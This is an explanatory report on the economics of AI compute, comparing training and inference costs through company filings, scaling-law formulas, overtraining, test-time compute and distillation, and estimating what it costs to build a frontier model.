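Groups of agents can use far more tokens. Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each, in 21 hours of searching biological datasets for Anthropic. The total is roughly what 105,000 short exchanges would use. A forecaster needs to know whether such a total includes input reloaded from a cache, since the table shows how much difference that can make.

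The number of days in service depends partly on other companies. According to Sacra, business customers often use several developers' models and move work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task. A forecast for one model therefore includes a guess about when competitors will release new ones. A few customers can also matter a great deal, since Anthropic's five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

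Recent growth is a poor guide to future growth, even one quarter ahead. Sacra, citing Anthropic's amended prospectus, reports that the company's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. If the second quarter's growth rate had continued, third-quarter revenue would have been $28 billion instead of $17 billion. Revenue isn't a direct measure of use, but price cuts lowered the third-quarter total by only about $600 million, a small part of the gap.

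Traffic also varies over the day. If the busiest hour has twice the average traffic and the developer rents enough chips to handle it, half of the chip-hours go unused unless researchers can use the idle machines.

### A low and a high case

The low case is a modest chat product that lasts six months. In the high case, the worked model has 100 million daily users, who together give it 10 million agent tasks a day. That is ambitious but well short of the largest service, ChatGPT, which Sacra estimates had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026.

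| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily users | 2 million | 100 million |
| Exchanges per user per day | 5 | 10 |
| Tokens per exchange | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Agent tasks per day | none | 10 million |
| Days in service | 180 | 365 |
| **Tokens served** | **3.6 trillion** | **1,750 trillion** |
| **Serving cost** | **$1.75 million** | **$1.6 billion** |
| Average number of H100s in use | 200 | 90,000 |
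| Serving's share, counting the $12.5 million pretraining run | 12% | 99% |
| Serving's share, counting $125 million of R&D compute | 1% | 93% |

The serving bill is almost 900 times larger in the high case because several guesses differ at once. The number of users differs by a factor of 50, and the number of exchanges, their length and the time in service each differ by a factor of about 2. Agent tasks account for a sixth of the high case's tokens and about a quarter of its cost.

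The high case probably overstates serving's share, though, because a company that earned enough to pay $1.6 billion for serving would normally spend much more than $125 million on its next models.

DeepSeek published figures for one day of traffic, when it processed 434 billion uncached tokens at a cost of $87,072. If every day were the same, the total cost of serving would equal DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost after 64 days, and serving would have used as many operations as pretraining after 102 days.

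A year of the same traffic would cost $32 million, or 85% of the combined cost of training and serving. If the final training run was a tenth of R&D compute spending, serving would be 36% of the combined cost of R&D compute and serving. The traffic included R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and counting the cost of training R1 would lower the 85% a little. DeepSeek published the models' weights, so other companies run them too, and DeepSeek's costs leave out that part of the models' lifetime computing.

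### Where "80 to 90%" comes from

People often say that inference takes 80% to 90% of a model's compute. The range goes back at least to 2019, before ChatGPT, and originally described demand across many customers and models, not the lifetime of one model. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) quotes an Nvidia estimate that inference made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload, and a similar figure of 90% from Amazon's cloud business. It cites a trade-press article and a company blog post, and gives no method for either figure. Both companies sold chips or computing for inference.

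Google and Facebook published lower figures based on their own machines. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and colleagues used Google's energy records for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Inference took about 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning, and training took about 40%. In *Sustainable AI* (2022), Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues reported that 10% of the power capacity of Facebook's AI machines went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference.

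These figures were derived methodically, but they are a weak guide to today's AI developers. Google and Facebook were running established products, such as search and recommendations, that handled enormous numbers of requests. A company whose main business is language models may do much more research for each request it serves. The figures also measure energy or power capacity, which may not divide in the same way as operations or money.

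### What the developers' accounts show

The most recent accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares. It is a preliminary prospectus, and its cover states that the information is incomplete and may change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the filed totals for the first half of the year: $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure, against revenue of $16.286 billion. These are the company's own figures and deserve more confidence than Downing's estimate that less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers.

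Even a large error in that estimate would not bring serving's share to 80%. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute. For serving to make up 80% of the total, it would have had to cost $24 billion, about $8 billion more than the company's revenue.

Epoch AI bases its 2025 split between training and inference on press reports. The Information reported spending of $4.1 billion on training, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The margin implies that providing the service cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treats all of that as inference compute.

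The later filing allows a partial check of the press reports. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra. Tully reports that each dollar of this spending brought in 67 to 69 cents of revenue in the last quarter, which implies about $3 billion more in spending. The year's total was therefore about $7.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown. The press reports were roughly right about the total, but the filing's category may be broader. If the $2.7 billion for inference is correct, inference's share of the total falls from 40% to 37%.

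On these figures, running the models cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, and Downing's estimate implies about 18 cents or less in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute did roughly triple, by its own measure, between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. But the cost of providing a service usually includes more than compute, so different accounting may explain some of this very fast fall.

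Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that $5 billion of this was for short-term capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts. A company could use its more expensive chips mainly for customers or mainly for research, and its spending would then be divided between the two differently from its computing.

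OpenAI has no public filing to compare. Press reports put serving at 26% to 31% of its compute spending in 2024, depending on how one spreads a multi-year research cost over time. Epoch AI's estimate of an even split in 2025 also relies on reported figures.

The fullest accounts for 2025 were leaked. The journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited statement for that year, and the Financial Times verified it (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, gives costs of $34 billion, including about $19 billion for R&D and nearly $6 billion for sales and marketing. The R&D figure includes researchers' pay as well as compute.

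A better starting point is the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, a figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If half of that went to serving models, serving cost about $8 billion. The leaked accounts leave about $9 billion after R&D and marketing, which is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it, since companies can classify the cost of serving free users in different ways.

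The table puts these figures together with those of MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Serving's share of compute spending | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26–31% | Press reports and Epoch AI's assumptions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Estimate from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 37–40% | Press reports, with a total partly checked against the filing |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | less than 33% | Filed total, estimated split |
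| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 21% | Company filing |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 5% | Company filing |

All the shares are far below 80%. They probably understate use of the American companies' models, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to those models and run them on their own chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that including this computing would raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals by about 25% each. If all the extra is serving, OpenAI's share for 2025 rises from 50% to 60%, and Anthropic's ceiling for early 2026 rises from 33% to 47%. Epoch AI's upper limit for OpenAI, an extra 50%, would raise its share to 67%, still below 80%.

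### One model, one company and the world

The claim about a model's lifetime can still be true, because a company's annual accounts include research for models it hasn't released. OpenAI's figures give very different percentages depending on what one compares with the $8 billion it spent on serving in 2025:

| Compared with | Amount | Serving's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final runs for models released from April 2024 to March 2025 | $0.48 billion | 94% |
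| Those runs plus a tenth of 2025's R&D compute | $1.28 billion | 86% |
| All R&D compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 62% |
| All R&D compute in 2025 | $8 billion | 50% |

The second row accounts for newer models, such as GPT-5, that OpenAI both trained and served in 2025, on the assumption that final training runs took the same share of R&D spending as in 2024. It may overstate the cost of training the models in use, since some of those runs were for models released later. None of the rows covers a single model's whole lifetime. Still, based on these rows, 80–90% seems plausible for a popular model if "training" means only the final run. It is too high for OpenAI if all its R&D compute counts as training.

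Growth explains the difference between the last two rows. Suppose serving each generation of models costs *r* times as much as all the R&D that produced it, R&D spending grows by a factor of *g* each year, and customers use each generation in the year after its development. Then in any one year,

$$\frac{\text{serving}}{\text{R\&D compute}} = \frac{r}{g}$$

If serving takes 80% of a generation's lifetime compute, *r* is 4. If R&D spending doesn't grow, serving also takes 80% of the company's annual compute. If R&D spending quadruples every year, the annual ratio falls to 1 and serving takes 50% of annual compute, even though it still takes 80% of each generation's lifetime compute.

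Anthropic's compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times what it had been a year earlier. If R&D spending grew at that rate and a full year passed between a model generation's development and its use, a serving share of less than a third in the annual accounts would correspond to less than about 68% over the generation's life. With a delay of six months, R&D spending would have only roughly doubled between development and use, and the upper limit would be about 51%.

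Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) probably used less than half of them. Its later median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the worldwide total. It lists smaller language-model companies, services running open-weight models, and recommendation systems among the likely users of the rest.

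Inference could therefore take most of the world's computing, but 90% would be hard to reach. If the five companies devoted half their chips to R&D, that work alone would use 19% of the world's total, so inference could take at most 81%, and only if nobody else trained anything. The one-half share is a guess for Google, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI is also unsure how quickly buyers install new chips. If only 12 million chips were running, inference's maximum share would fall to 74%.

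These limits are based on counting all R&D as training. But reinforcement learning, generating data and testing all involve running models, so more compute goes to inference than a company's accounts suggest. For example, if a developer used a third of its total compute for serving and a third of its R&D compute for generating text, inference would make up 56% of the total.

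## Choosing between more training and more inference

A developer can reach the same quality by training a large model briefly, training a smaller one for longer, or running a weaker model for longer on each question. These options split the lifetime cost differently between training and inference, and which is cheapest depends mostly on how many tokens the model will serve.

### The best model for a training budget

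With a fixed training budget of 6*PD* operations, a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the number of training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into size. Under this advice, a developer with ten times the budget would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Models of that period were therefore large and trained on relatively few tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of tokens.

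For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the optimiser's steps shrink during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it is.

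To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work has reproduced this ratio.

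Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss at the end of pretraining:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 used for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published values worse. The corrected formula is

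$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{P^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the original study. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the training tokens cuts the third by 22%.

### Adding the cost of serving

Chinchilla's rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and ignores what happens after release. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fixed the loss that the developer wants and looked for the model that reaches it with the least lifetime compute:

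$$\text{minimise } 6PD + 2PT \quad \text{with } L(P, D) \text{ held fixed}$$

A smaller model takes less compute to serve, so the more use a developer expects, the more it makes sense to train a smaller model on more tokens. Training on more tokens than would be best if only training compute mattered is called overtraining. "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer to reach that quality reduces the total compute for training and serving by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces the total by 28%.

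The worked model, with 150 tokens per parameter, is already overtrained. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.921. The table shows other models with the same loss and the amount of use for which each size minimises lifetime compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Served tokens for which this size is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 17 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | almost none |
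| 100 billion (worked model) | 15 trillion | 150 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 53 trillion |
| 80 billion | 26 trillion | 330 | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | 150 trillion |
| 60 billion | 74 trillion | 1,200 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 810 trillion |
| 50 billion | 214 trillion | 4,300 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 trillion |

A developer that cared only about training compute would choose 240 billion parameters and use a third less of it than the worked model. It would then use 2.4 times as much compute for each token served, which would cancel the saving after 11 trillion tokens.

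Now suppose the developer goes the other way and builds an 80-billion-parameter version. Its size penalty is 0.0778 instead of 0.0720, so the data penalty has to fall from 0.0316 to 0.0258 to compensate. That takes 26 trillion tokens, 11 trillion more than before, and training takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ more operations. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the general rule for the break-even point, which is the extra training cost divided by the saving on each served token:

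$$T_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{6\,(P_S D_S - P_L D_L)}{2\,(P_L - P_S)}$$

where *S* marks the smaller model and *L* the larger. The 80-billion-parameter model saves 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token and repays its extra training after about 89 trillion served tokens. With 100 million people each using 10,000 tokens a day, that takes 89 days.

The break-even comes sooner in dollars than in operations, because serving uses chips less efficiently than training. At the earlier prices and utilisation, the extra training costs $4.9 million, and the break-even falls to 51 trillion tokens if the model reads three tokens for each one it writes. Sardana and colleagues found a larger gap between operations and dollars. For 2 trillion served tokens, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters used only 1.3% more operations than the alternative that used the fewest, but cost 36% more than the cheapest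 one. They assumed 50% utilisation in training and 1% when writing tokens.

The longer run also delays the product. On the same 4,300 chips, the 80-billion-parameter model would take 84 days to train instead of 60.

Halving the worked model's size is much harder than shrinking it by a fifth. The 50-billion-parameter version needs 214 trillion training tokens and seven times the training compute, and its inference savings offset the extra training compute only after it has served about 550 trillion tokens. Below about 35 billion parameters, no amount of data is enough, because the size penalty alone exceeds the worked model's size and data penalties combined.

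In the high-use forecast of 1,750 trillion served tokens, the formula still gives a best size of roughly 55 billion parameters, trained on about 120 trillion tokens. The developer would struggle to find that much good text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supply of useful data limits how far overtraining can go. Repeating text helps, but less each time.

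### Does the formula hold for heavily overtrained models?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. Most had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. The examples above go far beyond that range. Sardana and colleagues tested higher ratios by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the smallest model reached 10,000, and the others had 1,000 or fewer.

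The loss kept falling in every case, and scores on question-answering and reasoning tests kept improving. But at high ratios of tokens to parameters, the loss fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. No version of the formula fitted the smallest model's longest runs well.

The choice of constants therefore makes a large difference:

| Constants from | Tokens needed with 80 billion parameters | Served tokens to repay the extra training | Tokens needed with 50 billion parameters |
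| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, uncorrected | 20 trillion | 18 trillion | 47 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 26 trillion | 89 trillion | 214 trillion |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 30 trillion | 131 trillion | 248 trillion |

The last row is rough, since Sardana and colleagues give their exponents to only two decimal places and used different data and a different model design. Still, their fit includes heavily overtrained models and roughly agrees with the corrected constants, which is reassuring. The uncorrected constants greatly understate the extra training compute that overtraining needs here. Sardana and colleagues used them to calculate their example savings, so those percentages would change with better constants.

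The engineer Harm de Vries suggested in 2023 that a model with less than about 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size can't catch up with a larger one, however long it trains. Sardana and colleagues saw no plateau and concluded that they had no evidence for such a limit. But a model's loss can keep falling forever without reaching the larger model's level, as the 35-billion-parameter floor shows. That floor is about 15% of the 240 billion parameters that would be best for training alone. Huang and colleagues, whom MIRI also cites, found that models below a certain size fail to learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity.

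Developers have heavily overtrained their models anyway. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion, or 24,000 per parameter, 1,200 times the Chinchilla amount. MIRI analyzed published models and found that their size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has been halving about every 15 months.

### Spending more at inference instead

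Developers can also do the opposite, using less compute for training and more for each answer. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In repeated sampling, it attempts the same question many times, and software or another model picks the best attempt. In search, a scoring model rates partial solutions, and the system continues only the promising ones.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 how far such exchanges can go, in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They expected these ranges relative to models of GPT-4's generation:

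| Kind of task | Inference compute per answer | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times more | about 10 times less |
| Tasks that divide into steps or easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times more | about 100 times less |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times more | 1,000 to 10,000 times less |
| Most tasks, in the other direction | at least 10 times less | 10 to 100 times more |

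The first row excludes tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills, because a model that never learned a date, for example, won't work it out by thinking for longer. Combining techniques helps less than one might hope, because two techniques often work in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

#### Why cheap checking matters

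Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right, called pass@*k*, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts will be correct 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will be correct 99% of the time. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, a hundred attempts will produce a correct answer only 1% of the time.

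But the user needs only one answer, so a person or a program has to pick out the correct attempt from the hundred. Software can do this almost for free if the task is to write a computer program that has good tests or a proof in a formal language. Villalobos and Atkinson observed the very large exchanges in the third row only for these two kinds of task. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, which looks too cautious now that software is a major use of AI agents. For a business plan or a medical opinion, checking the answer can cost as much as producing it, and the checker may be wrong.

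Additional attempts can even be harmful when checking is poor. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed a simple statistical model in which a judge with imperfect preferences selects among *k* attempts. Errors keep falling as *k* grows if the judge's preferences are close to the truth, but if they are far off, errors rise beyond a certain number of attempts because the system gets better at finding answers that the judge wrongly prefers. The same pattern appeared with small language models answering school mathematics problems.

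#### A small model against one 14 times larger

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tested the trade-off between training and inference on mathematics problems in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They compared a small model that used extra inference with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, giving both the same total compute.

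A model *M* times larger takes *M* times as many operations to train and to run. The smaller model can spend the whole difference on inference, so it can multiply its inference compute by

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where *R* is the number of tokens generated over the model's life for each pretraining token. With *M* = 14 and an *R* of 0.16, the smaller model can use about 258 times as much inference per question. At *R* = 0.79 the factor is 63, and at *R* = 22 it is only 16, because the training saving has to cover many more questions.

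The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and when *R* was low, while the larger model did better on hard questions and when *R* was high. None of the inference methods made much progress on the hardest questions, and heavy search sometimes reduced accuracy on easy ones because it exploited errors in the scoring model. When the small model revised its answers without a selection step, it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones.

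Snell and colleagues gave the larger model no extra training data or inference. A developer with the larger budget would probably spend some of it on both, so the comparison favours the small model. The experiment also predates models trained to reason at length, which use inference far more effectively. Neither point changes the role of *R*, though. Extra inference is a good way to save training compute when a model will answer few questions, but an expensive way when it will answer billions.

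#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

MIRI compared published scores of many models in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about ten times as much compute needed 111,300. MIRI describes this as an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14. The difference in operations is probably smaller. If the models with less training have a third as many parameters, 14 times the tokens take about five times the operations. Either way, the result falls within or below Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks.

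The comparison mixes models from different developers and dates, so it can't isolate the effect of training compute. A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute, and its score rose about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on the customer-service tasks in tau2-bench. MIRI found that scores eventually levelled off in every period it examined, though newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened.

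*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) suggests that a developer should train a model until further training barely increases the benefit of extra attempts, and then spend on more attempts. In its simplified theoretical model, the failure rate after *k* attempts falls roughly as *k*^−*β*, so halving the failures takes four times as many attempts if *β* is 0.5 and twice as many if *β* is 1. More training raises *β* up to a limit set by how hard the problems are. Levi assumes perfect checking of answers and tested the idea in simulations, on image labels and in a small mathematics experiment, so its value for frontier models is uncertain.

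Repeated sampling also strengthens the case for overtraining. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed one budget for training and another for inference, and let smaller models make more attempts. A 700-million-parameter model can make a hundred attempts with the operations that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. Across eight tasks, the best choice was a much smaller and more overtrained model than the Chinchilla rule gives. The researchers then trained such models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and confirmed that they did better, even after fine-tuning. The study counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, so the advantage would shrink when the right attempt is hard to identify.

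Reinforcement learning is a less straightforward substitute for inference. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts for OpenAI's o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, which examined his argument in February 2026, considers this evidence thin because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and training methods have improved since. But it agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which would mean that more training makes models more expensive to run.

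### Should the two budgets be about equal?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained large models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which takes as many operations as generating 30 trillion. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argued that a developer that minimises its costs should be expected to use similar amounts of computation for training and inference.

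Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 zettaFLOP for inference. If ten times more training would allow the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer could use 10 zettaFLOP for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

More generally, suppose that increasing training compute by *β* orders of magnitude allows the developer to reduce inference compute by *α* orders of magnitude. If it starts with *X* for training and *Y* for inference and moves a distance *t* along this exchange, the total becomes

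$$X \cdot 10^{\beta t} + Y \cdot 10^{-\alpha t}$$

If *X* and *Y* already give the lowest total, a small move in either direction can't reduce it, so the slope at *t* = 0 must be zero. Differentiating gives *βX* = *αY*, and the shares are

$$\frac{X}{X+Y} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\qquad \frac{Y}{X+Y} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If one order of magnitude of training replaces one of inference, the two should get equal shares. If it replaces two, then *β* = 1 and *α* = 2, and training should take two-thirds of the total.

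Erdil checks this with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. Starting from 150 each, the developer increases training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 189, and cuts inference by 0.2, to 95. The total falls to about 283 with no loss of quality, so the even split wasted compute. From a split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same move raises the total to 315, and the opposite move raises it to 317. The best split would make one budget ten times the other only if the exchange rate were at least ten to one, which is far from the values that Villalobos and Atkinson found.

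#### When the exchange runs out

The proof is sound, but the exchange rate between training and inference compute changes as the developer shrinks the model, with each further cut in parameters taking more training compute. Erdil considers this the most likely way for the conclusion to fail, and the loss formula shows how it could. At the worked model's size, cutting parameters by 1% takes about 1.2% more training compute, so serving should take 54% of lifetime compute, close to an even split. At 80 billion parameters, the same cut takes 1.9% more training compute, and the best share for serving is 65%. That share rises to 78% at 60 billion parameters and 86% at 50 billion.

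A serving share of 80% to 90% can therefore be the cheapest arrangement for a very popular model, if overtraining is the only way to trade more training compute for less inference compute. Other methods can extend the range of this tradeoff, such as pruning, which removes the least important weights and retrains the rest. Villalobos and Atkinson found that pruning image models could cut inference compute tenfold for about five times the training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that such tradeoffs have a useful range of a few orders of magnitude in many cases.

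Use has also grown far faster than an even split would allow. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI's service for outside developers processed more than 20 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, about 200 times Altman's earlier figure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes input tokens, some presumably reloaded from a cache. But at 20 trillion tokens a day, the service would process three times the training tokens of the model in the worked example in just over two days.

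#### When demand is uncertain

Erdil assumes that developers know how much people will use a model, but they choose its size months before release. Suppose the developer of the worked model gives the low-use forecast a 90% chance and the high-use forecast a 10% chance. Building the 80-billion-parameter version costs an extra $4.9 million. In the low case, it cuts a $1.75 million serving bill by a fifth, so the developer loses about $4.6 million overall. In the high case, the developer saves about $315 million after paying for the extra training.

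The developer gains about $27 million on average but will probably lose money. Zhao and Ren explain that the average saving depends only on average demand when unit costs are fixed, while the probability of saving anything depends on the whole range of possible demand. A large company that releases many models can rely on the average, but a start-up with money for only one may reasonably prefer to avoid the likely loss.

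Competition limits how many future tokens the developer should count on serving. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. If extra training would take two years to pay for itself through cheaper inference, it may never do so, because customers will have moved to a cheaper model.

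#### What counts as training

Erdil's argument concerns training compute that a developer can trade for inference compute while keeping model quality constant. The final training run allows this trade, since the developer can train a smaller model for longer. Most research compute doesn't, because an experiment that finds a better design may lower the cost of both training and inference.

OpenAI's roughly even split between R&D and serving in 2025 therefore only weakly supports Erdil's argument. If final training runs took a tenth of the R&D compute, serving took about ten times as much compute as those runs, a much larger gap than the argument implies.

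### Distillation

Distillation is another way to spend more compute on training and less on inference. A large model, the teacher, produces text or probabilities, and a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate them. The teacher's worked solutions can be much better training material for a particular task than ordinary text, so the student may do that task well even if it is too small to match the teacher overall.

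For example, the worked model could teach a student with 20 billion parameters. Pretraining the student on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The teacher then uses 2 × 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens, and the student uses 1.2 × 10²³ to learn from them. The total is about 2.1 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the worked model's training compute. Serving the student instead of the teacher saves 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the savings match that total after about 13 trillion tokens. The developer still has to train the teacher, but can use it to teach several students.

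This student is well below the 35-billion-parameter floor, so it can't match the worked model's loss on general text. Distillation makes sense when users need only some of the teacher's abilities. A company might send routine questions to the student and keep the teacher for difficult ones.

The student can also learn from answers that took the teacher a lot of inference. The teacher might attempt each mathematics problem a hundred times, software would keep the correct attempts, and the student would learn from them to solve similar problems in one attempt. Snell and colleagues propose feeding the results of extra inference back into a model in this way. The developer pays for the extra inference once, during training, instead of repeating it for every user.

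Other methods use more compute on each training example without making the model larger. Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters to pause periodically and reprocess recent text, improving the stored results that later tokens use. Processing each stretch of text twice roughly doubled the training compute. On unfamiliar computer code, a model trained this way matched the ordinary model's loss with less than half as much preceding text, and one extra pass slowed generation by under 3%. If this works at larger scale, a developer that has run out of new text could still use extra training compute to improve a model that is cheap to serve.

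Distilled models may be less capable than their test scores suggest. Epoch AI describes heavily distilled models as more brittle and says they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities as agents, however developers train them. A distilled model that matches the larger model it learned from on a benchmark may still fail more often on unusual requests. If failed work has to be repeated or sent to the larger model, distillation saves less.

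## Working out who can afford to build a frontier model

Almost any organisation can afford to run a capable model, and many could afford to train one that would have led the field a few years ago. But building a frontier model takes a research programme that costs more than $10 billion a year in compute alone. The few companies that can afford such a programme have also reserved hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of future computing capacity.

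### Four abilities and what they cost

The table uses the late-November price of $2.95 per H100-hour and leaves out staff and data.

| Ability | Example | Compute cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running an existing model | The worked model on eight H100s for a year | $207,000 |
| Adapting a model | LoRA training on 100 million tokens | $80 |
| Adapting a model | Reinforcement learning on the scale of MiniMax-M1's | $760,000 |
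| Training a good model behind the frontier | Pretraining the worked model at 40% or 20% utilisation | $18 million or $37 million |
| Training a good model behind the frontier | All R&D compute, if that run is a tenth of it | $180 million to $370 million |
| Building a frontier model | One year of R&D compute | $12 billion to $25 billion |

The first two abilities depend on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An organisation with only a few requests a day would do better to buy tokens from a service than to rent eight chips. In the LoRA example, collecting 100 million tokens of good training text would cost far more than the 28 chip-hours.

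The low end of the frontier range is twice the roughly $6 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. For the high end, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, the high end is $25 billion.

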